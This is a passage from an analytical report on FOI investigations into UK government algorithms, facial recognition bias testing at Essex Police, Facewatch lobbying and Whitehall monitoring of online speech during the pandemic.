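Hurfurt's persistence put him in a small group. Currie and Spring (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the UK*, divide their 51 requests to the DWP into three periods:

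| Period | Requests | Fully successful | Partly successful | Refused | Information not held |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018–2022 | 21 | 3 | 9 | 7 | 2 |
| 2022–2023 | 12 | 0 | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| From 2023 | 18 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Total | 51 | 7 | 24 | 16 | 4 |

The study does not fully support Currie's statement that, with one exception, the DWP released DPIAs only to people who complained to the Commissioner. Its tables list eight requests in which the DWP released DPIAs, but the study reports a complaint to the Commissioner in only four. Two of the other four were early requests about data sharing, and the later two concerned Targeted Case Review and bank data.

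The DWP still treated requesters unequally. After completing its fairness analysis of the Advances model in February 2024, it twice refused requests for the model's fairness or equality analysis, then gave the fairness analysis to someone else in August. Complaints can force the department to reconsider a request, though they do not always lead to more disclosure. In August 2023, the ICO (2023) ordered a fresh response to another request for IRIS assessments because the DWP had not considered everything the requester asked for.

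The study is not independent of Big Brother Watch. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Automating Universal Credit research cited in major reports criticising effect of welfare*, Currie and Spring developed it with the group so that *Suspicion by Design* could use the findings. Readers can still check most of the study because the requests are public.

Sometimes a requester wins and still receives nothing. In a July 2026 case, another man had asked how the DWP chose when to move people from older benefits to Universal Credit. Solicitors Journal's *Lotz v Information Commissioner* reports that the tribunal found the department held more information, including code, contrary to the Commissioner's decision. But providing it would have exceeded the cost limit for central government, which is £600, or 24 hours at £25 an hour. Answering the tribunal's questions had already taken about that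 long, and extracting the code would have taken an estimated 70 hours more. The department had finished moving claimants seven months before the ruling.

### Has disclosure shrunk?

Hurfurt says he has seen a "real retreat in transparency" over five years. In the Currie and Spring study, the DWP refused a third of requests in the first period, a quarter in the second and a third in the last. It answered a larger share in full in the last period than in either earlier one, so the outcomes do not show a steady decline.

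The redactions grew heavier from about 2020, which gives his claim more support. But the earlier papers concerned data sharing, while the later ones mostly concern fraud detection and predictive models, so the department may have grown more secretive or may simply have received requests for more sensitive documents. The DWP even became more open about DPIA 1300, which it first released with heavy redactions and then released in a much fuller version to a person who asked in October 2023.

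Hurfurt's better comparison is the General Matching Service, a system that checks benefit records against other data. In 2025 he asked for documents very similar to ones already public, and he says the DWP refused to release them or newer versions. Since the system is the same, a change of subject cannot explain the refusal, which is good evidence that the DWP has become less open about this one system.

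Besides bad press, Hurfurt blames the growing complexity of models and their integration into ordinary government work. Complexity explains little in the case of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), whose models Currie describes as fairly traditional machine learning. A department can also publish a data protection impact assessment or an error rate without explaining every calculation inside a model.

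### Trade secrets and procurement

Hurfurt's main concern about councils is whether they understand the tools they buy. Many have little money and no machine-learning specialists, so they rely on suppliers to explain their own products. His "red line" is that the state should not use a tool for important decisions if it cannot explain those decisions to the people affected.

He concedes that section 43, the commercial interests exemption, is legitimate, but a practical reform could work within it. The exemption governs what a council must release to the public and gives a supplier no right to withhold information from the council. A contract could require the supplier to give the council every factor and weight, and the results of bias tests. The council could then meet its equality duties even if it withheld the details from the public.

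If a council held a supplier's full list of factors, it could claim section 43 in response to an FOI request, and the Commissioner could weigh the company's interests against the public's. That can't happen when the supplier never gives the council the list. Suppliers would object that anything a council holds is open to FOI requests, and Hurfurt says Xantura knew this when it withheld its full list. He has not worked out a detailed reform. He wondered whether the regulator should have powers to inspect such tools, but said he was "an investigator, not a policy maker".

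### Is Hurfurt right about the 2025 Act?

Hurfurt also argues that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 "gutted" the protections against decisions made without human involvement. Big Brother Watch (2025) had written a briefing on the Bill for its Commons committee stage, so he was a participant in the debate.

He is right that the Act loosened the restriction on solely automated decisions. It replaced Article 22 of the UK's data protection regulation with Articles 22A to 22D, which generally permit such decisions but keep tighter limits on those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. While the Bill was before Parliament, the American digital rights group EFF (2025) published a joint letter warning that police could therefore base automated decisions on postcodes or regional accents, which can act as proxies for race or other characteristics.

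His claim that the Act hugely weakened people's right to know about these decisions is less convincing. Article 22C requires organisations to give people information about significant automated decisions, and to let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Separate rules allow the police to withhold these safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, provided a human reconsiders the decision as soon as reasonably practicable.

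Hurfurt also warned that ministers could exempt whole categories of decision. Article 22D comes close to allowing this. With Parliament's approval, the Secretary of State can make regulations on what counts as meaningful human involvement and which decisions are significant enough for the safeguards to apply.

The Act could also help some claimants, because the safeguards apply unless a decision has "meaningful" human involvement. A council officer's involvement is unlikely to count as meaningful if the officer could raise a risk score but never lower it. People would still need to discover that software had scored them. Hurfurt calls this a catch-22, because challenges generally have to come from affected individuals, who often do not know they are affected.

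### How well do departments follow the transparency standard?

The government's alternative to piecemeal requests is the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for public records of how official bodies use algorithms. It launched in November 2021 and became mandatory for central departments on 6 February 2024. The DWP published its first record on 10 February 2025, for a tool used with Employment and Support Allowance.

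A requester asked the DWP for a list of the other AI tools it planned to register. The DWP refused because it intended to publish the records eventually, although it had no timetable. The ICO's *Decision notice* (2025) ordered it that September to disclose the list. Some of the tools were in use or close to it, and the notice rejected an indefinite delay as unfair.

Publication has since sped up. In May 2025, Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* reported 36 new records over the previous few months, 26 of them from central departments and their associated bodies. The OECD's *Designing transparency for government AI* put the total at 125 by April 2026. It also reported that departments had met a target to publish records by the end of 2025 for all the relevant tools they had identified by March 2025. Tesseract Academy's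 *Algorithmic transparency corpus*, compiled by a private firm, counted 136 records from 73 bodies by August 2026, with the DWP among the most frequent publishers. Hurfurt's complaint in August 2025 that departments were refusing to comply was fair about the DWP's slow start, but it no longer describes the department.

Nobody can calculate a full compliance rate, because the government has no complete list of its AI tools. The minister Ian Murray confirmed this in February 2026, in an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). Murray also said that the standard is government policy, not law. Officials enforce it partly through spending controls: a team must promise to publish a record before it receives money for a relevant tool. This gives officials more leverage over new purchases than over old systems. The standard is not mandatory for councils and police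 forces, which buy many of the tools that worry Hurfurt.

A published record may also leave out the details that requesters most want. The government's guidance, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*, allows bodies to withhold information that could harm law enforcement or commercial interests, or help people game a system. The DWP and councils refuse FOI requests on much the same grounds. Counsel's *Good decision making* reports that in September 2025 the Public Law Project's own register listed nine automated tools in welfare administration. The register rated six as having low transparency, three as medium and none as high.

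## What did they find about facial recognition and the monitoring of online speech?

Outside the transparency standard, FOI requests are still one of the main ways to learn how facial recognition is spreading. Big Brother Watch used them to examine a minister's dealings with one supplier and a police force's evidence that its system was fair. A third investigation covered government monitoring of online speech.

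### Facewatch, the minister and the regulator

Facewatch's system scans shoppers' faces and sends an alert when someone on a watchlist walks in. By July 2023 it was in nearly 400 British shops, according to Biometric Update's *Facewatch caught in more controversy after closed-door meeting with UK Home Office*. A year earlier, Big Brother Watch had complained to the ICO about Facewatch and one of its customers, Southern Co-operative, arguing that shops were putting people on secret watchlists without due process.

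Chris Philp, then policing minister, met Facewatch's founder, Simon Gordon, on 8 March 2023, while the ICO was still investigating the company. Minutes that Big Brother Watch obtained through an FOI request record a discussion of "retail crime and the benefits of privately owned facial recognition technology" and a plan for officials to write to the ICO. In *Serious questions for Home Office Ministers over facial recognition lobbying* (2023), Big Brother Watch's advocacy manager, Mark Johnson, said the meeting appeared to have led officials "to lean on the ICO". The minutes alone are weak evidence of that, because a department can properly tell a regulator what it thinks.

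The emails that The Observer published that September are stronger evidence. After the meeting, a senior Home Office official told the ICO that Philp, a minister, would write to the Commissioner if the ongoing investigation did not go Facewatch's way. The official added that they could "head that off" if the ICO was about to act in the company's favour, according to Biometric Update's *UK Home Office accused of lobbying for Facewatch*.

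It is less clear who obtained the emails. Neither Biometric Update nor Big Brother Watch's *Damning evidence shows Minister secretly lobbied the independent data regulator* (2023) identifies who did. The group's staff page credits Hurfurt with revealing the lobbying, but Johnson spoke for the group on both the minutes and the emails.

The Home Office said Philp had not tried to influence the regulator. That is hard to reconcile with the email, unless the official misrepresented what Philp intended. The ICO denied that the Home Office had influenced its investigation, and nothing in the emails contradicts this. The ICO concluded in March 2023 that the law permitted Facewatch's system, but that the company's policies had broken data protection law on eight points. When Facewatch advertised itself as fully compliant, the ICO objected and asked it to stop using the regulator's logo. Johnson replied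 that Facewatch "got off scot-free" while regulators elsewhere in Europe had issued multi-million-pound fines for similar surveillance. The comparison suggests the ICO was lenient, but does not show that Philp was the reason.

### What the Home Office could withhold about the meetings

On 1 August 2023, three days after Big Brother Watch publicised the minutes, someone asked the Home Office for full copies of the minutes and briefing papers. The department released the minutes with redactions and withheld the briefing. The ICO upheld both decisions in March 2024, having already approved the redactions in another case that January. The ICO's notice does not name the requester.

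The redactions relied on section 35 of the Act, which covers information about making government policy. The Home Office had to show only that the text related to policy and that the public interest favoured secrecy, not that disclosure would cause harm. It said the hidden passages showed the minister's thinking on what the government's position should be and how legislation might reflect it. The ICO accepted that ministers needed a "safe space" while the policy was still developing and, for the briefing, that officials would give less candid advice if they expected publication. The requester had called the redactions excessive but offered no specific public interest arguments. The ICO was in an awkward position because it had to decide how much the public could see of a meeting that had led officials to press it about its own investigation.

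Philp met Facewatch again on 22 May 2024, this time with its chief executive, Nick Fisher. The Home Office at first withheld everything about the meeting, then agreed to release part of the briefing. In March 2025 the ICO let the department withhold the rest, including all the minutes. The ICO again accepted the need for a safe space, and found that disclosure would be likely to harm Facewatch and the customers named at the meeting, though it was not persuaded that Facewatch would stop talking frankly to ministers if the papers came out. By then Philp had left government, but the Home Office still described the policy as live, and a department can use section 35 for as long as a policy remains unsettled.

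### The evidence behind Essex Police's system

Essex Police began regular use of live facial recognition in August 2024, with software from the Israeli company Corsight. Big Brother Watch obtained the force's equality impact assessment through FOI, and Hurfurt led the public criticism of it in May 2025. In 2020, the Court of Appeal had ruled against South Wales Police in a case brought by Cardiff resident Ed Bridges. The court held that the public sector equality duty requires a force to make reasonable enquiries about possible discrimination. Essex could therefore breach the duty by failing to make those enquiries, even if its system later proved fair.

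Hurfurt's best-known point was that the assessment justified its alert threshold with tests of another company's algorithm. The software gives each possible match a score and alerts officers only above a chosen level. Essex said it would use 0.6 or higher because errors were even across demographic groups at that level. But the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), Britain's measurement institute, had established this for software from NEC, which the Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use, according to Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment*. A score of 0.6 in one company's software has no fixed equivalent in another's. Essex also used a threshold of 0.55, not 0.6, in every deployment, according to its revised assessment, *Equality impact assessment* (Jennings, 2026).

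The force had also repeated Corsight's claim that its algorithm had the lowest "bias differential", 0.0006, of any tested by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Computer Weekly could not find the figure in NIST's published results. Jennings later explained that it was the gap between the highest and lowest false match rates among four groups. Out of every 10,000 comparisons between two different people, the software wrongly matched them 11 times for Black women and five times for white women, a difference of six in 10,000, or 0.0006.

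On the same figures, Black women were more than twice as likely as white women to be wrongly matched. Subtracting one rate from the other makes the gap look tiny because both rates are low. In NIST's wider comparison, which also divides people by age and region of origin, the most affected group had 113 times as many false matches as the least affected. At least 21 other algorithms had a smaller ratio.

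These tests also compared one face with another, whereas police compare each passer-by with a whole watchlist. At one false match per 1,000 comparisons, Essex's average watchlist of 2,000 people could produce about two false matches for every passer-by. The force had recorded only four false matches in 2.6 million scans by February 2026, so its live system evidently works very differently from the test. Corsight's figure is therefore weak evidence of how evenly errors are spread among the people police scan.

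The assessment's third source was a 2022 test by the US Department of Homeland Security. Hurfurt pointed out that the test measured how well the software recognised people it was supposed to recognise. It did not compare false matches, which lead officers to stop the wrong person.

Essex replied that its contract required the supplier to ensure sufficient testing, and that the University of Cambridge and the NPL were doing more. The force reported more than 50 deployments, nearly 70 arrests and one false match, which it blamed on a poor photograph. It did not explain why it had cited tests of another company's algorithm. Corsight called the criticisms "partial, manipulated and misleading" but did not say which facts were wrong. Karen Yeung, a professor at Birmingham Law School, thought the assessment was "clearly inadequate" and could not satisfy the equality duty.

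Hurfurt later said that Essex Police had deployed a system it "had not even tested", which is a slight overstatement. The force had told Big Brother Watch that by January 2025 it had done no "formal or detailed" testing, but Jennings describes a two-day acceptance test in July 2024 with officers of different ages, sexes and ethnicities. Such a short trial could show that the equipment worked, but was unlikely to show whether very rare errors affected some groups more than others.

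### What the independent tests found

Both sets of results came out in March 2026. The Cambridge researchers had sent 188 actors past police cameras in Chelmsford in February 2025. The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) used recordings of 401 people, mostly actors and extras, walking through police deployments in 2022. These are the results at Essex's threshold:

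| | Cambridge | NPL |
|---|---|---|
| People on the watchlist whom the software identified | 50.7% | 89% |
| Difference by ethnicity | About 10 more Black than white people identified per 100 | 94% of Black men, 86% of white men |
| Was the difference statistically significant? | Yes | No |

Essex told journalists that the first study indicated potential bias while the second found no statistically relevant bias. But both studies found gaps in the same direction and of similar size, about 10 percentage points in the first and eight in the second. A non-significant result means chance could plausibly explain the gap, not that the gap is absent. Together, the studies are decent evidence that the software recognises Black people on a watchlist more readily than white people.

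This is a different problem from the one Hurfurt warned of in 2025, that facial recognition often misidentifies women and people of colour. False matches were rare in both studies. The NPL found only three even with a watchlist of 180,000, far too few to compare groups. *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, by Wilding and Booth, reports that four of the six people misidentified in the Cambridge study were Black, although only a quarter of the participants were. If every participant had been equally likely to be misidentified, four or more of the six would be Black about 4% of the time. The researchers thought the imbalance "unlikely to be due to chance alone", whereas Jennings summarises the study as finding no disparity in incorrect identification. Six cases are too few to settle the matter, but they do not support Jennings's summary.

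The NPL judged the system equitable at a threshold of 55 (the same as 0.55), but not at 50 with a watchlist of 18,000. At 50, false match rates differed significantly between groups, and the worst-affected group had more than one false match per 1,000 people. Police guidance suggests staying below that rate.

### Why Essex stopped, and how it started again

Essex last used the system on 26 August 2025 before a pause of about seven months. The public learned of the pause only in March 2026, when the ICO published an audit of the force. The ICO explained in *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026) that Essex had stopped after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, and urged all forces to test routinely for bias.

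The force has given two explanations for the pause. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) attributes it to the Cambridge results. Jennings also mentions three false matches in the nine days before the pause. One came from an image of only 1.9 kilobytes, which the system should have rejected. Essex had told Computer Weekly three months earlier that it had fixed the problem with poor images. Another involved a good-quality photograph of a missing child and scored 75, so even a much higher threshold would not have prevented it.

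Big Brother Watch (2026) quoted Hurfurt as saying that the group's warnings "have now been borne out". His warning about inadequate testing was borne out, since proper tests found a disparity that the original assessment had missed. It is unknown whether his criticism contributed to the pause. When Computer Weekly asked Essex Police for its article *Essex Police halts live facial recognition over bias and accuracy risks*, the force cited the studies and did not mention the group. The force had also told the magazine in May 2025 that Cambridge was already testing the system.

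Essex Police resumed using facial recognition in April 2026 and kept the threshold at 55. The police's chief scientific adviser, Paul Taylor, had advised that a higher setting risked missing offenders and that anything below 50 would need an exceptional reason. The force also relied on Corsight's assurance that it had reduced the disparity, and on the force's own review of past alerts and arrests, which found no demographic differences. But a review of alerts cannot detect this kind of bias, because the software misses white people on the watchlist more often, and the people it misses generate no alert.

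In the first 22 deployments after the restart, police scanned 353,000 faces and made 57 arrests with no false matches, according to a Corsight announcement reported in Biometric Update's *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches*. This is encouraging but does not show that the system has improved, because the earlier rate of four false matches in 2.6 million scans would have produced only about 0.5 false matches over that many scans.

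### *Ministry of Truth* and its three kinds of evidence

*Ministry of Truth* mainly covered three bodies that monitored online discussion of the pandemic. The Counter Disinformation Unit, then in the culture department, looked for false claims and could refer posts to social media companies. The Rapid Response Unit in the Cabinet Office tracked media coverage until it closed in August 2022. The Army's 77th Brigade, which specialises in information warfare, assisted. The launch statement, Big Brother Watch's *Inside Whitehall's Ministry of Truth* (2023), quotes Silkie Carlo but doesn't name a lead investigator.

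The FOI releases are the best evidence of what officials did with the information. In April 2020 a member of the Rapid Response Unit asked Facebook to "urgently" delete a post by a courier who said he would be delivering Covid tests the next morning. The Cabinet Office disclosed at least six such requests from that month. In November the unit alerted the Department of Health to a Daily Mail article that questioned the government's epidemic modelling, and warned that "these damaging claims could affect compliance". The department called the article misleading in a tweet, which it deleted after a row.

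Dozens of public figures made subject access requests, which showed whose words the units had kept. David Davis, a Conservative MP who sits on Big Brother Watch's board, was in a "vaccine hesitancy" report for arguing that vaccine passports were discriminatory. A contractor flagged Alex de Figueiredo, who researches confidence in vaccines, for questioning whether all children should be vaccinated. Mark Johnson found that a report on Covid misinformation included his tweet of a petition on Parliament's website. The Green politician Caroline Lucas was in an "Election Disinformation Report" for calling Boris Johnson a liar, according to *Ministry of Truth*, Big Brother Watch's web page for the campaign.

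Replies to well-known critics will naturally contain criticism, and they cannot show how much of the units' work concerned anything else. They therefore cannot establish the group's claim that the units "spent much of their time" monitoring dissent.

The whistleblower, a former or serving member of the 77th Brigade, said the brigade was "monitoring the UK population" to gauge reactions to government policy. The Ministry of Defence had always maintained that the brigade had never taken "any kind of action against British citizens". Both statements could be true if reading and reporting people's posts does not count as action. But Big Brother Watch says the Army also claimed that the brigade's operations were directed strictly overseas, and the whistleblower's account contradicts that.

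In December 2023 the group published military files that support the whistleblower's central claim. Big Brother Watch's *RELEASED* (2023) lists the brigade's reports to the Cabinet Office for 27 and 28 March 2020, which it says tracked narratives from MPs and the mainstream press. The files also include four requests for military help for the Counter Disinformation Unit. According to the group, these show that RAF intelligence personnel took part, and that officials approved the work while recognising it could look like "spying" or "psyops". Two daily reports are not enough to establish how much the soldiers collected over the whole pandemic. Big Brother Watch asked for months of reports, but only a handful seem to have survived.

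### Did the government monitor narratives or people?

The government replied to media coverage in June 2023. Its *Fact Sheet on the CDU and RRU* said the Counter Disinformation Unit studied "narratives and trends", had never monitored individuals and did not monitor political debate. It said the unit referred posts to platforms only if they posed a risk to public health, safety or national security and appeared to break the platform's rules, and that the platform decided what to do. It described the Rapid Response Unit as "like a digital cuttings service" that named people only as examples of coverage and kept no dossiers. A minister told Parliament that content reviewed by officials might "incidentally" include names and social media handles, according to Parallel Parliament.

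Big Brother Watch's *Fact checking the Government’s ‘fact sheet’ on the Counter Disinformation Unit* (2023) answers the fact sheet point by point. Its clearest success is against the statement that the Rapid Response Unit "never had any contact with social media companies", which the email to Facebook disproves. The fact sheet's claim about political debate is nearly as weak, since vaccine passports and lockdowns were among the most contested policies of the time.

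The group also obtained figures from Twitter, which found that only 42% of the posts the Counter Disinformation Unit reported had broken its rules. So either the unit often misjudged posts, or it reported them without applying its own test. The figure also supports the government's statement that platforms made their own decisions. The fact sheet's main statistic, that over 95% of referrals concerned state-backed disinformation, covers only the period since Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, so it is of little use for judging referrals during the pandemic.

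Much of the remaining dispute depends on what "monitoring individuals" means. If officials search for posts about vaccine passports and save one by David Davis, they have collected a critic's speech, but they have targeted him only if they choose him because he is a critic and follow what he posts. The documents amply prove collection. They also show an intermediate practice, in which officials or contractors put ordinary political opinions into reports labelled as disinformation and circulated them. That could damage a person's reputation inside government even if nobody was following their posts.

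The evidence of targeting is much weaker. The Daily Mail case comes closest, because officials prompted a public attack on a critical article, but they were reacting to one story. None of the examples the group has publicised shows officials following a named critic over time or compiling a dossier.

Secrecy makes this difficult to rule out. By June 2023 Big Brother Watch had sent at least 20 FOI requests about the Counter Disinformation Unit. The department rejected 19 in full and answered the other with heavily redacted minutes. Ministers personally approved 14 of the refusals, and the department argued that revealing even the unit's budget would undermine its work.
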